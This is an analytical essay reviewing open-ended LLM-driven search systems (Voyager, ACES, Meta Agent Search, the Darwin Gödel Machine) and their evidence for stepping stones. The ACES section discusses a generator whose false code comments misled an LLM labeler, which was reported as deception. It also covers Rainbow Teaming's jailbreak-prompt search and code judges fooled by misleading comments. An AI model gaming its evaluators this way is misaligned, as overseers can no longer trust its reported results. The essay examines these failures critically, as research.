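In one ablation, Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4's choice of task with a random draw from a list of 101 items that Voyager had obtained. The number of items Voyager obtained fell by 93%, to about four per run. They explain that some tasks are too hard if attempted out of order. For example, a random draw can call for a diamond sword before the character has cut down a tree.

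The result shows that the order of tasks matters in Minecraft, but it is weaker evidence that GPT-4 chose well. A fairer baseline would choose at random among tasks that the character could already attempt. In the Picbreeder rebuild, random selection produced almost as much variety as the model did, so such a baseline might not do badly here.

Voyager also beat a hand-designed curriculum, but the comparison favored Voyager. The score counts distinct items, while the human list has ten tasks and ends with mining one diamond, so an agent that follows it perfectly will collect little else. Wang and colleagues fairly object that a fixed list ignores the character's current situation and takes expertise to write, but they did not test a human list that aimed at variety.

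### From wood to iron

The hand-designed list gives the steps for making iron tools, which Voyager made in every run. The player first mines three logs, then makes a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe. The wooden pickaxe can break stone, so the next task is to mine eleven pieces of cobblestone. The player uses three for a stone pickaxe and eight for a furnace, then mines three pieces of iron ore with the stone pickaxe, smelts them into ingots in the furnace, and combines the ingots with two sticks to make an iron pickaxe.

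The number eleven comes from working backwards from the end of the recipe. Each item on the list is a prerequisite, and any experienced player could say in advance why it is there. The more unusual items in Voyager's collections fit the same pattern. Scaffolding needs bamboo and string, and the spyglass that one run made needs amethyst and copper.

A separate experiment gives direct evidence that GPT-4 knew such routes. Wang and colleagues moved the character to a new world with an empty inventory and assigned it one of four targets: a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword, a bucket of lava or a compass. GPT-4 broke each target into subgoals. Even without the skill library, Voyager succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts within 50 iterations. With the library, it succeeded in all 12 and was usually faster.

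The diamond pickaxe also allows a rough comparison between aiming at a goal and exploring freely. Without the skill library, Voyager made the pickaxe in two of three attempts when that was its target, taking 36 iterations on average. The same version made no diamond tool in three free runs of 160 iterations. The samples are tiny, and Voyager was also doing other tasks in the free runs. But these results suggest the opposite of those from the hard maze, where robots that sought the exit usually got stuck in dead ends. Aiming at a goal seems to work well when the system already knows the steps. This is compatible with Lehman and Stanley's argument, but it means the argument explains little about Voyager's results in Minecraft.

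### What the published data can test

The published data aren't enough to apply the ancestry test to Voyager. Tracing its lineages properly would require an ordered task log or a record of which programs drew on which earlier ones, and the data include neither.

Wang and colleagues tested Voyager without its skill library. Its discoveries tended to level off late in the run, and it took 29 iterations to reach iron instead of 21, although it made stone tools slightly sooner. This is reasonable evidence that storing working programs helps over a long run. However, the proposer does not consult the library, so removing it affects the agenda only indirectly, by making some tasks harder to finish. The team did not report a test of the agenda, which would remove the lists of completed and failed tasks.

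The library is also poorly suited to finding unexpected connections. Voyager asks GPT-3.5 for general advice on the current task, adds feedback from the game, and retrieves the five stored programs whose descriptions have the closest embeddings to the combined text. If the advice for making an iron pickaxe mentions smelting ore, the search will probably find the smelting program. But the search doesn't favor a program that could help for a reason nobody had thought of. The design assumes that useful earlier work resembles the current plan, which is nearly the opposite of the stepping-stone argument.

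The prediction test cannot be run on Voyager either, because Wang and colleagues do not publish each task's outcome. It is also unclear what distance from the goal would mean, since the goal is to discover diverse things and almost any task helps with that. For the same reason, Voyager could hardly drift from its stated goal except by repeating tasks or proposing impossible ones.

### When the prompt asked for buildings

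Two years later, *VoyagerVision* (Smyth and Suglia, 2025) removed the ban on building. It replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model that can read images, and gave all three copies of the model screenshots from the character's point of view, so the critic could now see structures such as walls.

Smyth and Suglia first changed the model while keeping the original goal and the ban. Voyager with GPT-4o took 11 iterations to make a wooden pickaxe and 19 to make a stone one, and it made an iron one within the 30-iteration limit in two of three runs. Adding screenshots made little difference. GPT-4o was slower than the original model, but Smyth and Suglia point out that Wang and colleagues had written the prompts for GPT-4, and had to add a rule telling GPT-4o to make a crafting table early.

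They rewrote much of the proposer's prompt for the full system. The goal became to "build as many diverse things as possible" and to be the best Minecraft builder in the world. They replaced the request for rare resources and better tools with one for "a small step forward from what I have built previously". The sample task changed from getting a log to making a wooden pole three blocks high.

VoyagerVision's agenda accordingly shifted to building, and it collected materials mainly for that purpose. Over 12 runs of 50 iterations each, it completed an average of 2.75 different structures per run and succeeded in 39% of its building tasks. The structures were simple, comparable to the poles, walls, stairs, pyramids and portals that Smyth and Suglia assigned in separate building tests. The sample pole, the request for small steps and the model's limited skill may each partly explain this simplicity.

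The critic still made mistakes when it had screenshots. In the building tests, it reported 20 successes in 50 attempts, and a manual check confirmed 18. Both false successes were among the four pyramids it approved. In a free run, any such error would put an unfinished building on the list of completed tasks, and the system would choose its next "small step forward" as if the building were finished.

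Smyth and Suglia had asked for the new agenda, so it was not drift. It is better evidence of how closely these systems follow their prompts, since much the same loop led to iron armour with one prompt and wooden poles with another. The experiment can't show whether GPT-4o would have chosen to build if the prompt had merely allowed it, because Smyth and Suglia lifted the ban and introduced a new goal and a new example at the same time. Testing this would mean deleting the ban, keeping the original goal and leaving the screenshots on.

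## ACES: programming puzzles filed under skills they did not need

Voyager's designers wrote one broad goal and let GPT-4 pick each task. In ACES (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023), a system that writes programming puzzles, a program draws the topic of each round at random and a language model has to write a puzzle that fits it. Each topic is a combination of skills from a list of ten, which includes sorting and searching, string manipulation, recursion, and grid problems. A puzzle either needs a skill or doesn't, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. The aim is to find solvable puzzles for as many of them as possible.

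The language model therefore does not influence the intended agenda, which is as varied as random sampling allows. The puzzles may still not follow that agenda, and ACES uses a language model to check whether they do.

### One round of the search

Each puzzle consists of two short Python functions. The first, *f*, is a test, and the second, *g*, produces an answer that should pass it. In one example, *f* checks that a string contains 1,000 copies of the letter "o" with no two side by side, and *g* repeats "ho" 1,000 times.

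A round begins with a target combination of skills. The program picks the three example puzzles whose recorded skills are closest to the target, two from the system's own earlier puzzles and one from P3, an existing collection. The generator, a 2023 version of ChatGPT, receives the examples and the target and writes new puzzles that are supposed to require the target skills. A Python interpreter then runs *f* on the answer from *g*, and the program discards the puzzle if the test fails.

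The labeler is the same ChatGPT model with a different prompt. It lists the skills needed to understand and solve each surviving puzzle. The program stores each puzzle in the archive cell for its list, even if that list differs from the target. Pourcel and colleagues say hitting the target matters less than producing a valid puzzle in a new cell.

The interpreter is the only check that doesn't depend on a language model's judgment, and it can't test whether a puzzle needs recursion. If the labeler gets that label wrong, nothing later in the round corrects it.

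### Ten labels on two scripts

Dharna and colleagues describe an ablation that started the archive with only three puzzles. The generator began to put a detailed comment above its code, listing skills the puzzle supposedly required, such as tree traversal or string manipulation, but the code itself was a simple, unrelated script. The labeler tagged each puzzle with the skills named in its comment, so most of the archive's cells filled up and the system counted the puzzles as highly varied.

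The count can be far off. Suppose an archive holds ten puzzles built from two scripts, and each puzzle is labeled with a different skill in a comment.

| Puzzles | What the code asks for | Skills the comments claim | Cells by label | Cells by content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Any five-letter word | Sorting, trees, strings, grids, recursion, stacks | 6 | 1 (strings) |
| 4 | Two numbers that add up to ten | Counting, mathematics, bit manipulation, optimization | 4 | 1 (mathematics) |

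The labels fill ten cells, and the code fills two. Another measure that Pourcel and colleagues used, entropy, goes wrong in the same way. It is

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of puzzles in cell *i*. By label, each cell holds a tenth of the puzzles, so *H* = log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, the highest value that ten puzzles can reach. By content, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4, and *H* is about 0.97 bits.

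This matters for detecting a system that repeats one family of tasks. In the invented archive, an alarm that measured variety by the labels would not go off, even though the system kept writing the same two scripts. An alarm based on the targets would also fail, because they are drawn at random and stay varied whatever the generator writes. Diverse topic labels are evidence of a diverse agenda only if somebody has checked them against the work.

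### Selection or deception

Dharna and colleagues call this episode "Code Generator Deceives LLM Labeler". They write that the generator was lying about the skills, and that this spared it the effort of writing complex code. The way ACES works suggests a simpler explanation.

ACES steers its generator through the prompt, using earlier puzzles as examples. The conference version of the paper, *ACES* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2024), kept this arrangement. ACES does not reward the generator for filling a cell or penalize it for writing long programs. Labeling affects the generator only when an archived puzzle is reused as an example.

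The 2023 prompt also repeats several times that the new puzzles must require the target skills. A model that can't combine trees, grids and bit manipulation in one puzzle can still write a comment that mentions all three, since a real puzzle of that kind might well have such a comment. If the labeler relies on the comment, the program files the puzzle under those skills and shows it to the generator when a similar target comes up. The puzzle's comment then matches its listed skills but its code doesn't, and the generator may well imitate that mismatch. Starting from three puzzles probably made this worse, because the system had few sound examples to draw on.

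A selection process that kept whatever the labeler accepted could therefore have produced everything the 2026 account describes. The word "deceives" also implies that the generator wrote the comments in order to change the labels. One could test this by telling the generator that nobody will label its puzzles and checking whether the false comments become rarer. Dharna and colleagues report no such test. When they asked researchers for stories, they acknowledged that seeing such systems as mischievous or clever is anthropomorphizing.

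Their collection also includes a similar failure, which the researcher involved explains without mentioning lying. Rainbow Teaming searches for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers, and stores them in an archive. A second model scored how likely each answer was to be unsafe. Mikayel Samvelyan, who worked on the project, recalls that some mutated prompts were so unusual that the scoring model mistook safe answers for unsafe ones. The search favored those prompts, and the archive filled with attacks that didn't work. The team switched to a judge that compared answers with each other, which was harder to fool.

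The ACES archive is just as inaccurate under the simpler explanation, but the explanation affects what one should fix. If selection caused the false labels, a better labeler should remove most of them, whereas a generator that was trying to get false labels might look for another way to get them.

### Hiding the comments

According to Dharna and colleagues, the team fixed the problem by showing the labeler only the raw Python solution, without its description. A puzzle could then no longer end up in the cell for trees just because a comment claimed that it used tree traversal.

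Even in code without comments, a function name like "traverse_tree" might suggest a skill that the function doesn't use. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) tested how easily such superficial cues influence language models that evaluate code. The researchers added six kinds of misleading cue to programs in five languages, and all the models were highly susceptible. Comments declaring the code correct typically made the verdicts more favorable, as did longer variable names, even when the increase in length was very small. Larger models were not reliably more robust.

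Those models were evaluating code in general, not listing the skills it needed, so the evidence for ACES is indirect. Still, it makes it less likely that the labeler's mistakes were specific to one old version of ChatGPT. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) audits three more recent code judges for related weaknesses, including a tendency to treat long comments as a sign of rigor. An interestingness judge that reads task descriptions can be influenced in the same way, and so can a model that reviews papers written by another model.

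### How accurate the labels were

For the 2023 version, the team hand-labeled 60 puzzles from the ACES run with the most diverse labels and compared the results with ChatGPT's labels. ChatGPT did well on most skills but sometimes missed ones that were present, particularly stacks and queues, and grid problems. Pourcel and colleagues point out that people also find this labeling hard, and that labels needn't be perfect to push a search towards variety.

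To check the accuracy of ChatGPT's skill labels, the researchers drew 30 puzzles at random and chose another 30 to represent rare skills. While doing this, they noticed that ChatGPT had labeled some puzzles with all ten skills. They inspected these puzzles, found that they did not really combine all ten, and excluded them from the second group. Including them would have crowded out better examples of the rare skills, but the exclusion also removed some of the worst labels from half of the accuracy check.

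The team checked each skill separately, but each cell stands for an exact combination of skills. If a hypothetical labeler found each skill a puzzle needs with probability 0.75, and its errors were independent, it would find all three skills of a three-skill puzzle only 0.75³, or about 42%, of the time. It might also add a skill the puzzle doesn't need. So a labeler that is usually right about single skills can still put many puzzles in the wrong cell. These errors can also inflate the number of filled cells, since two nearly identical puzzles can land in different cells if the labeler mislabels one.

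The 2023 paper includes an example from ELM, a comparison method that has the language model alter existing puzzles. The puzzle asks whether a list contains a name of a given length, and the program checks the names one by one. The puzzle's labels include recursion and dynamic programming, although the code uses neither and its comment doesn't mention them. This version of ELM organizes its archive with text embeddings and ignores the skill labels, so the labeler can evidently make such mistakes even when the search does not reward them.

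The main experiments in the conference version were larger, with 20 skills and up to five per puzzle, which gives 21,699 possible cells. Pourcel's online summary, *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models (ACES)*, reports that the system filled up to 700 of these, or about 3%, far more than the other methods did. That comparison is probably sound if the labeler was about equally unreliable for every method, but the figure of 700 is less certain.

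The newer system also measures a puzzle's difficulty by how often another language model (Llama-3-70B in the main experiments) fails to solve it, and it favors hard puzzles when choosing examples. This gives some protection against false comments, because a trivial script is usually easy to solve even when its comment is false. On average across 11 language models, the puzzles were three times as challenging as those in existing benchmarks, a result that doesn't depend on the skill labels.

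Embeddings offer another check on variety. In the 2023 experiments, ACES produced the most varied puzzles according to two of three embedding models. On the third, a version of ELM that used the skill labels came first. This is reasonable evidence that the variety wasn't only in the labels. However, an embedding of a whole puzzle includes its comments, so a false comment can also make two scripts with identical code look different. Removing the comments before computing the embeddings would prevent this.

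### A change that no label recorded

When the team read the generated puzzles, they found a change they could not describe with the ten skills. In the original puzzles, *f* checks an answer and *g* contains the algorithm that finds one, but in many of the generated puzzles *f* did the difficult work and *g* only supplied some input. For example, one puzzle in the sorting cell has an *f* that sorts whatever list it receives and returns the result. Its *g* returns five numbers, and almost any other list would pass.

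The label on that puzzle is defensible, because the labeler was told to identify the skills needed to understand and solve the problem, and the code contains a sorting algorithm. But solving the puzzle requires no sorting. If the designers wanted puzzles that exercise the listed skills, this is agenda drift, and even a perfectly accurate labeler could have missed it. The team confirmed the pattern by comparing the lengths of the solutions with the lengths of the tests. It appeared in every method they tried, though it was less severe in the simplest, which repeatedly showed ChatGPT three P3 puzzles and asked for more.

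That simple method also produced the best training data in the 2023 experiments, although its puzzles were the least varied on every measure. To compare the methods, the team trained a small language model on each method's puzzles and tested it on P3 puzzles it had not seen. Pourcel and colleagues suggest that the shift of work from *g* to *f* may be part of the reason for the result, since a model trained on puzzles with trivial solutions gets little practice at solving problems. They also note that the simple method's puzzles stayed closer to the kind used in the test. According to Pourcel's summary, the later system's puzzles were more useful for training than those of other generators when the test problems were hard.

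## Meta Agent Search: designing new agents from an archive of old ones

Unlike ACES, which drew a new topic at random for every puzzle, Meta Agent Search keeps to one topic for a whole run and lets a language model decide how to tackle it. Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) introduced the system in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*. They give the model a benchmark, such as a set of school maths questions, and ask it to design agents that answer the questions well. An agent here is a program that calls a language model one or more times before it gives an answer. The simplest agent calls the model once and tells it to reason step by step. A more complex one might collect five answers, use further calls to criticise them, and then choose one.

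The model reads an archive of all earlier designs before it writes a new one. Hu and colleagues name the early designs that they believe led to their best agent. A second team later tested the effect of earlier discoveries by repeating the search with them hidden.

### How the system makes a design

Hu and colleagues used a 2024 version of GPT-4 as the designing model, which they call the meta agent. The archive starts with hand-designed agents from the research literature. In each round, the meta agent reads the whole archive, including the code and score of every design. It then explains its idea for a new agent, names the agent, and writes one Python function, "forward", which takes a question and returns an answer. A framework of under 100 lines handles the calls to the language model.

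The meta agent reviews its proposal twice before anything runs. In the first review, it compares the design with the archive, replaces the design if it isn't interesting enough, and looks for mistakes. In the second, it checks the code against a list of common errors. The system then runs the new agent on validation questions. If the code crashes, the meta agent sees the error message and can try to fix it, up to five times. Finally, the system adds the new agent to the archive with its score, however low.

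So the proposer itself judges whether a design is interesting, before the result is known. Nothing removes a design that turns out badly, whereas the judge in the glider example could discard a poor flight.

The meta agent can write nearly anything inside the "forward" function, but Hu and colleagues fixed the benchmark, the scoring, the framework, the number of rounds (25 or 30) and the cheaper model, GPT-3.5, that runs inside the finished agents. A run on maths questions therefore can't switch to chemistry, though it could still drift by repeating one family of designs. The prompt discourages this with an instruction to seek the highest possible score through "interestingly new agents", and it ends with an instruction in capitals to think outside the box.

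### What it designed

Hu and colleagues ran separate searches on four question-answering benchmarks. For each benchmark, the table shows the scores of the best hand-designed agent, the agent the search found, and the result of a search that started from an empty archive. The reading comprehension row gives an F1 score, which credits partly correct answers, and the other rows give the percentage correct.

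| Benchmark | Best hand-designed agent | Meta Agent Search | Meta Agent Search, no seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 65.8 | 79.4 | 73.9 |
| School maths in several languages | 39.0 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| Questions from many subjects | 65.9 | 69.6 | 68.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 31.6 | 34.6 | 32.7 |

The gains in reading and maths are large. The other two gains are about the size of the uncertainty in the scores (roughly 3 points either way). Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge for many of the harder questions, and no arrangement of calls can supply that knowledge.

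The best maths agent, the Dynamic Role-Playing Architecture, also did well on other sets of maths problems, scoring 69.5% on one of them, against 43.6% for the best hand-designed agent. The top three maths agents also beat every hand-designed agent at reading comprehension, with scores between 70.4 and 71.9. On science questions, however, they scored between 28.6% and 29.9%, slightly below the best hand-designed agent. The agents found by the search were useful beyond the original questions, though mostly on tasks where careful working helps more than knowledge.

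Three of the printed designs illustrate the style. In the Multi-Step Peer Review Agent, four "experts" (the same model with different role descriptions) each answer a science question, criticise one another's answers and revise their own. A final model call then decides the answer. The Divide and Conquer Agent splits a question into parts, hands them to experts and merges the results. The Verified Multimodal Agent makes a visual representation of a maths problem and has another call check it before working out the answer.

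### The ARC run and its stepping stones

Hu and colleagues describe one search in more detail, on puzzles from ARC. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other. They used easy puzzles with grids no larger than 5 × 5, and the agents had to write a program that carries out the rule.

In round 3 the meta agent produced a design that makes several step-by-step attempts, refines each one and combines the best. Later designs tended to reuse this pattern. Round 5 added feedback from diverse sources, round 11 added experts who judge particular traits, such as efficiency or simplicity, and round 12 added feedback that imitates a human reviewer. The best agent of the run, the Structured Feedback and Ensemble Agent, uses all of these ideas. According to Hu and colleagues, the three feedback ideas were stepping stones that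 did not score highly when they first appeared but worked well when later designs combined them.

The agent answered 13.7% of the test puzzles correctly, and the best hand-designed agent answered 8.0%. With 60 puzzles and five attempts at each, those rates equal about 41 and 24 correct answers out of 300. Hu and colleagues also picked their top three ARC agents by score on these same test puzzles, which favours a search with 25 candidates over a list of five hand-designed agents.

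On the ancestry test, the low early scores support the claim. But the ancestors are recognisable by name as parts of the result, and nothing in the sequence resembles an alien face turning into a car. The system records no parents, because the meta agent sees every earlier design in every round, so Hu and colleagues reconstructed the lineage by reading the designs. They do not trace the ideas from the other rounds to see how many led nowhere. Their prompt also told the meta agent to look for "insights, lessons, or stepping stones" in the archive, so it was following an instruction when it reused earlier ideas.

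The agent's printed code gives some reason to doubt that the three ideas helped. The agent first asks GPT-3.5 for five candidate programs and drops any that fail on all the example grids. For each remaining program, it collects comments from a simulated human reviewer and from experts on efficiency, readability and simplicity. It combines these comments with the test results and revises the program up to three times. Finally, it takes the three programs that pass the most examples and asks for a final answer.

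The feedback that three stepping stones supposedly made possible gets scrambled when the program joins the comments. A line meant to avoid redundancy splits the text into single words and puts them in a Python set, which deletes repeated words and does not preserve their order. The advice "Do not swap the rows; swap the columns" could reach the revising step as "columns the rows; Do not swap". A language model can guess something from this, but it can't tell whether to swap the rows or the columns. The printed program may not be exactly the one that ran, because Hu and colleagues renamed some variables for publication and a later line would fail as printed. Still, the line that scrambles the words doesn't look like a product of renaming.

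Advice on readability also seems unlikely to raise the score, which depends only on getting the output grid exactly right. Much of the agent's success could come from making five attempts and testing them on the examples. Removing each kind of feedback in turn would settle this, but the team did not report such an ablation.

Hu and colleagues did run the top three ARC agents with other language models, and the results support the same conclusion. With Claude Sonnet, the Structured Feedback and Ensemble Agent scored 38.7%, about the same as the 39.3% scored by Self-Refine, a hand-designed agent that criticises and revises its own answer. Another discovered agent scored 48.3%. Hu and colleagues remark that stronger models did better with simpler feedback and more refinement. They infer that GPT-3.5 needed the elaborate mechanism because it is poor at judging answers, but it's equally possible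 that the mechanism never helped much.

### Inventions or recombinations

The same few motifs recur in the published designs: several attempts followed by a vote or a final decision, critics, expert roles, and repeated refinement. All of them were in the archive before the first round. One seed design samples five answers and combines them. Another, Self-Refine, has a critic and a loop of revisions. In a third, models with roles such as "Physics Expert" debate for two rounds. The design from round 3, which Hu and colleagues call a crucial stepping stone, is close to a combination of the five-answer design and Self-Refine.

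Some elements go beyond the seeds, since none of the hand-designed agents splits a question into parts or draws up a visual representation and checks it. But the prompt also encourages the meta agent to borrow from academic papers, and breaking a hard problem into easier ones is an old idea. Most of what Hu and colleagues published seems to be recombination, and they themselves compare the process to crossover in evolution, where offspring mix the traits of their parents.

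The designs still have some value, since a good combination can be hard to find, and the maths and reading scores did rise. But they are weaker evidence about stepping stones, because a researcher in 2024 who knew the seeds could easily have suggested voting over refined answers. That predictability makes the step more like Voyager's iron pickaxe than Stanley's alien.

The search without seeds complicates this a little. It still beat the hand-designed agents on all four benchmarks, and in maths it beat the ordinary search by 14 points. Hu and colleagues suspect that the missing examples led to broader exploration. But even with an empty archive, the meta agent could draw on what GPT-4 had learned about prompting methods in training, and the prompt describes it as deeply familiar with them.

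### Hiding the earlier designs

Starting without seeds removes the human designs but keeps the system's own discoveries in view. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, instead kept seven seeds in the archive and varied how many of the discoveries the meta agent could see. In one version it saw everything, as in the original system. In another it saw only the seeds, so no design built on earlier discoveries. In a third, which they call evolutionary, it saw the seven best-scoring designs so far, whether seeds or discoveries.

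They used the same four benchmarks as Hu and colleagues, again with GPT-4o as the designer and GPT-3.5 inside the agents. Each search lasted 30 rounds, and they ran every version three times. The searches scored designs on 128 questions (32 for science, with five attempts at each). The team then took the agent with the best score from each search and tested it on 200 new questions, or 160 for science. These are the test results, averaged over the three runs:

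| Benchmark | Best seed | Saw all designs | Saw seeds only | Saw the seven best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| Maths | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| Many subjects | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| Science | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

Showing the meta agent all the earlier designs gave worse results on every benchmark than showing it none of the discoveries. With three runs each, the smaller gaps could easily be due to chance. The maths gap of more than 10 points is harder to attribute to chance, and it accounts for nearly three quarters of the difference between the averages.

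El and colleagues also conclude that the evolutionary version improved on both others. That holds for the questions used during the search, where its fifteen best designs averaged 53.1, against 51.2 for the version that saw only seeds and 44.0 for the one that saw the whole archive. On new questions, the evolutionary version finished slightly behind the seeds-only version. The results support the conclusion that choosing good parents beat showing the whole archive, but they provide much weaker evidence that it beat ignoring the discoveries altogether.

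The seeds-only result is a problem for the stepping-stone argument. That version has no outer loop, so it amounts to asking GPT-4o for 30 separate designs and keeping the best, which still beat the best seed by almost 7 points. Much of the apparent progress in such a search may come from having many tries.

In the original experiment, Hu and colleagues reported 53.4% in maths for a search that saw the full archive, while three similar searches by El and colleagues averaged 41.2%. The two teams tested on different samples of questions and may have differed in other details, but the original search may also have been lucky. Hu and colleagues' confidence intervals show how precisely they measured each finished agent, not how much a second search might differ.

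### Why more history might hurt

El and colleagues do not isolate the reason. One possibility is that an archive that keeps every failure gives the meta agent more and more mediocre code to imitate. The seven-best rule avoids this. Long prompts may also be harder to use well.

The demand for novelty could also matter, if El and colleagues kept that part of the original prompt. When a model has to propose something unlike every design it is shown, each added design rules out another sensible option. Lehman and Stanley's robots could always find new empty space in the maze without outer walls, and a model can similarly always make an agent design new by adding another critic. The agents from the full-archive version cost the most to run on average, which fits this explanation.

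El and colleagues also calculated how many questions an agent would have to answer before its better performance paid for the search that produced it. In the seeds-only version, the break-even point was about 15,000 questions for reading comprehension and the many-subjects benchmark. In every other case, the designed agents never became cheaper per correct answer than the best seed.

### How different the designs were

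To see whether the agents behaved differently from one another, El and colleagues recorded which questions each one got right and compared the records in pairs. If agents *i* and *j* answer *nᵢ* and *nⱼ* questions correctly, and *nᵢⱼ* of those are the same questions, the similarity is

cos(*sᵢ*, *sⱼ*) = *nᵢⱼ* / √(*nᵢnⱼ*).

A value of 1 means the agents succeed on exactly the same questions. The evolutionary version produced the most similar agents, the seeds-only version slightly less similar ones, and the full archive the least similar. El and colleagues conclude that the agents often lack variety, so deploying several together would add little.

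The low similarity under the full archive may not be an argument for it, because this measure makes weak agents look different from each other. If two agents each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly and their successes are unrelated, they will share about 64 correct answers, which gives a similarity of 0.8. Two unrelated agents that each answer 20 correctly will share about 4, which gives a similarity of 0.2. El and colleagues acknowledge this bias and say that a second measure, which counts the questions on which two agents differ, showed similar trends.

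They also counted the questions that at least one of the 90 agents from three runs could answer. On average, the seeds-only version covered 95.9%, the evolutionary version 94.4% and the full archive 94.2%. The maths figures are more informative, because two of the benchmarks are multiple choice, and 90 agents guessing at random would cover almost everything on those. In maths, the seeds-only version covered 95.3% and the full archive 89.1%. Part of the apparent variety under the full archive probably came from agents simply getting questions wrong.

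These figures measure only the agents' answers, and two agents with quite different structures can get the same questions right. Finding out whether the meta agent kept returning to one family of designs would require comparing the agents' code.

### Better ways to read an archive

El and colleagues tested only a few ways of reading an archive, so their results don't show that archives are useless. Later systems read them differently. In *Meta-Harness* (2026), for example, a coding agent has access to a file system with the code, scores and execution traces of all earlier designs. It chooses which files to open, with no rule about which design to build on.

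In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of showing an agent its past attempts, keeping the rest of the system the same. Their agents made 50 or 100 successive attempts at a machine-learning competition or at speeding up code for graphics processors, using three models, two of them from OpenAI's GPT-6 family. The baseline showed the most recent attempts in full and discarded the rest. Showing a short digest of every attempt instead, and letting the model expand any digest, raised scores by 8.6% on average. A single rolling summary of the older attempts raised them by only 0.3%.

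The digests covered 42 past attempts on average, compared with about 6 for the baseline, and took up less of the prompt. More history helped here, whereas it seems to have hurt in agent design. The difference could be because the digests are much shorter than full programs, the models are newer, or the task is to improve a solution without requiring each attempt to be interestingly new. Tam and colleagues did not test a version without past attempts, so their result favours digests over the baseline but doesn't show how much the history helped in total.

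The removal test can therefore come out differently for the same archive. If results improve when researchers remove the archive, it may have held nothing useful, or the system may have been reading it badly.

An archive can contain useful information that a system fails to extract, as an experiment in *ADIAS* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows. ADIAS improves agents for tasks with many steps, such as customer service, household chores in a text-based simulation, and a crafting game. It keeps a running list of recurring failures, the repairs it has tried and their results, and uses the list to decide which earlier design to build on. Over ten rounds with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, its agents averaged 88.8 on three benchmarks. When the team replaced the list with a raw archive of designs, scores and traces, the average fell to 52.7, below a hand-written agent's 61.3. In the crafting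 game, this version kept returning to two high-scoring designs and failed to detect that its agents were typing "get quartz" where the game required "get 1 quartz".

Jiang and colleagues also tested a version that kept the list but always built on its best-scoring design, and it averaged 73.8. In their traces, a revision that fixed one problem but lowered the total score dropped out of the lineage, and the system had to work out the same repair again later, which may explain the result. The full version did not have this restriction, and in the crafting game it built on the design from round 9, which had not raised the success rate but had made progress on other problems. Here the current score was a poor guide to a design's later value, much as Lehman and Stanley would predict. But the system chose that design for its progress on problems already on the list, so it is a weaker example of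 a stepping stone that nobody could have recognised in advance.

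## The Darwin Gödel Machine: coding agents that rewrite themselves

In Meta Agent Search, the model that designs new agents stays the same even as its designs improve. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had the agents redesign themselves. Their system is a growing collection of coding agents, which use a language model to fix bugs and add features in software. An older agent produces each new one by editing its own code.

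The Darwin Gödel Machine provides the most direct test of the stepping-stone argument among systems built on language models. It records every agent's parent, so researchers don't have to infer lineages from the agents' designs. It also scores every agent that can still edit code, including those that led to no improvements. Researchers can therefore check whether the best agents had mediocre ancestors and whether an agent's score predicts how good its descendants will be.

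The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber describes in *Goedel Machines*. It can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the change is worthwhile. Such proofs are not feasible for a coding agent. For example, an extra tool may help one language model but hinder another. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced proof with testing.

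### How an agent edits itself

The first agent is deliberately simple. It consists of a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024), a short prompt and two tools. One tool runs commands. The other can view and create files, but can change an existing file only by replacing its entire contents. An agent may rewrite its prompts, tools and workflow, but not the language model.

In each iteration, the system picks a parent agent from the archive. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, receives the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one improvement, which must be useful for any software project, and writes it up as a feature request. The parent then implements the request in its own code, creating a child agent. The agents that edit the code therefore change over the run, but o1 chooses the edits throughout. The system's agenda is the sequence of improvements that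 o1 proposes.

The main benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects. A child first attempts 10 tasks to check whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. If it then solves over 40% and ranks among the two best agents so far, it attempts another 140, for a total of 200. The second benchmark, Polyglot, contains programming exercises in several languages and uses a similar but shorter sequence. The archive keeps every child that can still edit code, even one that scores below its parent.

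### How the system picks a parent

The choice depends on how well an agent scored and how many children it already has. Let α be the share of tasks the agent solved, and *n* the number of its children that can still edit code. The agent's weight is

*w* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*).

The first factor rises with the score, most steeply around 50%. The second falls to a half after one working child and to a third after two. An agent's chance of becoming the next parent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose the archive holds three agents:

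| Agent | Tasks solved | Working children | Score factor | Children factor | Weight | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.500 | 0.2 | 0.100 | 24% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 1 | 0.269 | 65% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 1 | 0.047 | 11% |

Agent A has the best score, but B is far more likely to be the next parent because it has no children yet. If none of the three had children, their chances would be 61%, 33% and 6%.

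Zhang and colleagues call the second factor a "novelty bonus", but it measures only how often the system has already built on an agent. An agent that works in an unusual way gets no extra weight, and no part of the system judges how interesting an agent is. This makes it much more conservative than Lehman and Stanley's novelty search, which ignores the goal altogether. The score still strongly affects which agents the system selects, though a mediocre agent keeps a small chance of being selected.

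### What eighty iterations produced

On SWE-bench, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% over 80 iterations, each producing one new agent. About half of the new agents (51.3%) could still edit code. The run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. A leading human-designed open-source agent using the same language model scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks.

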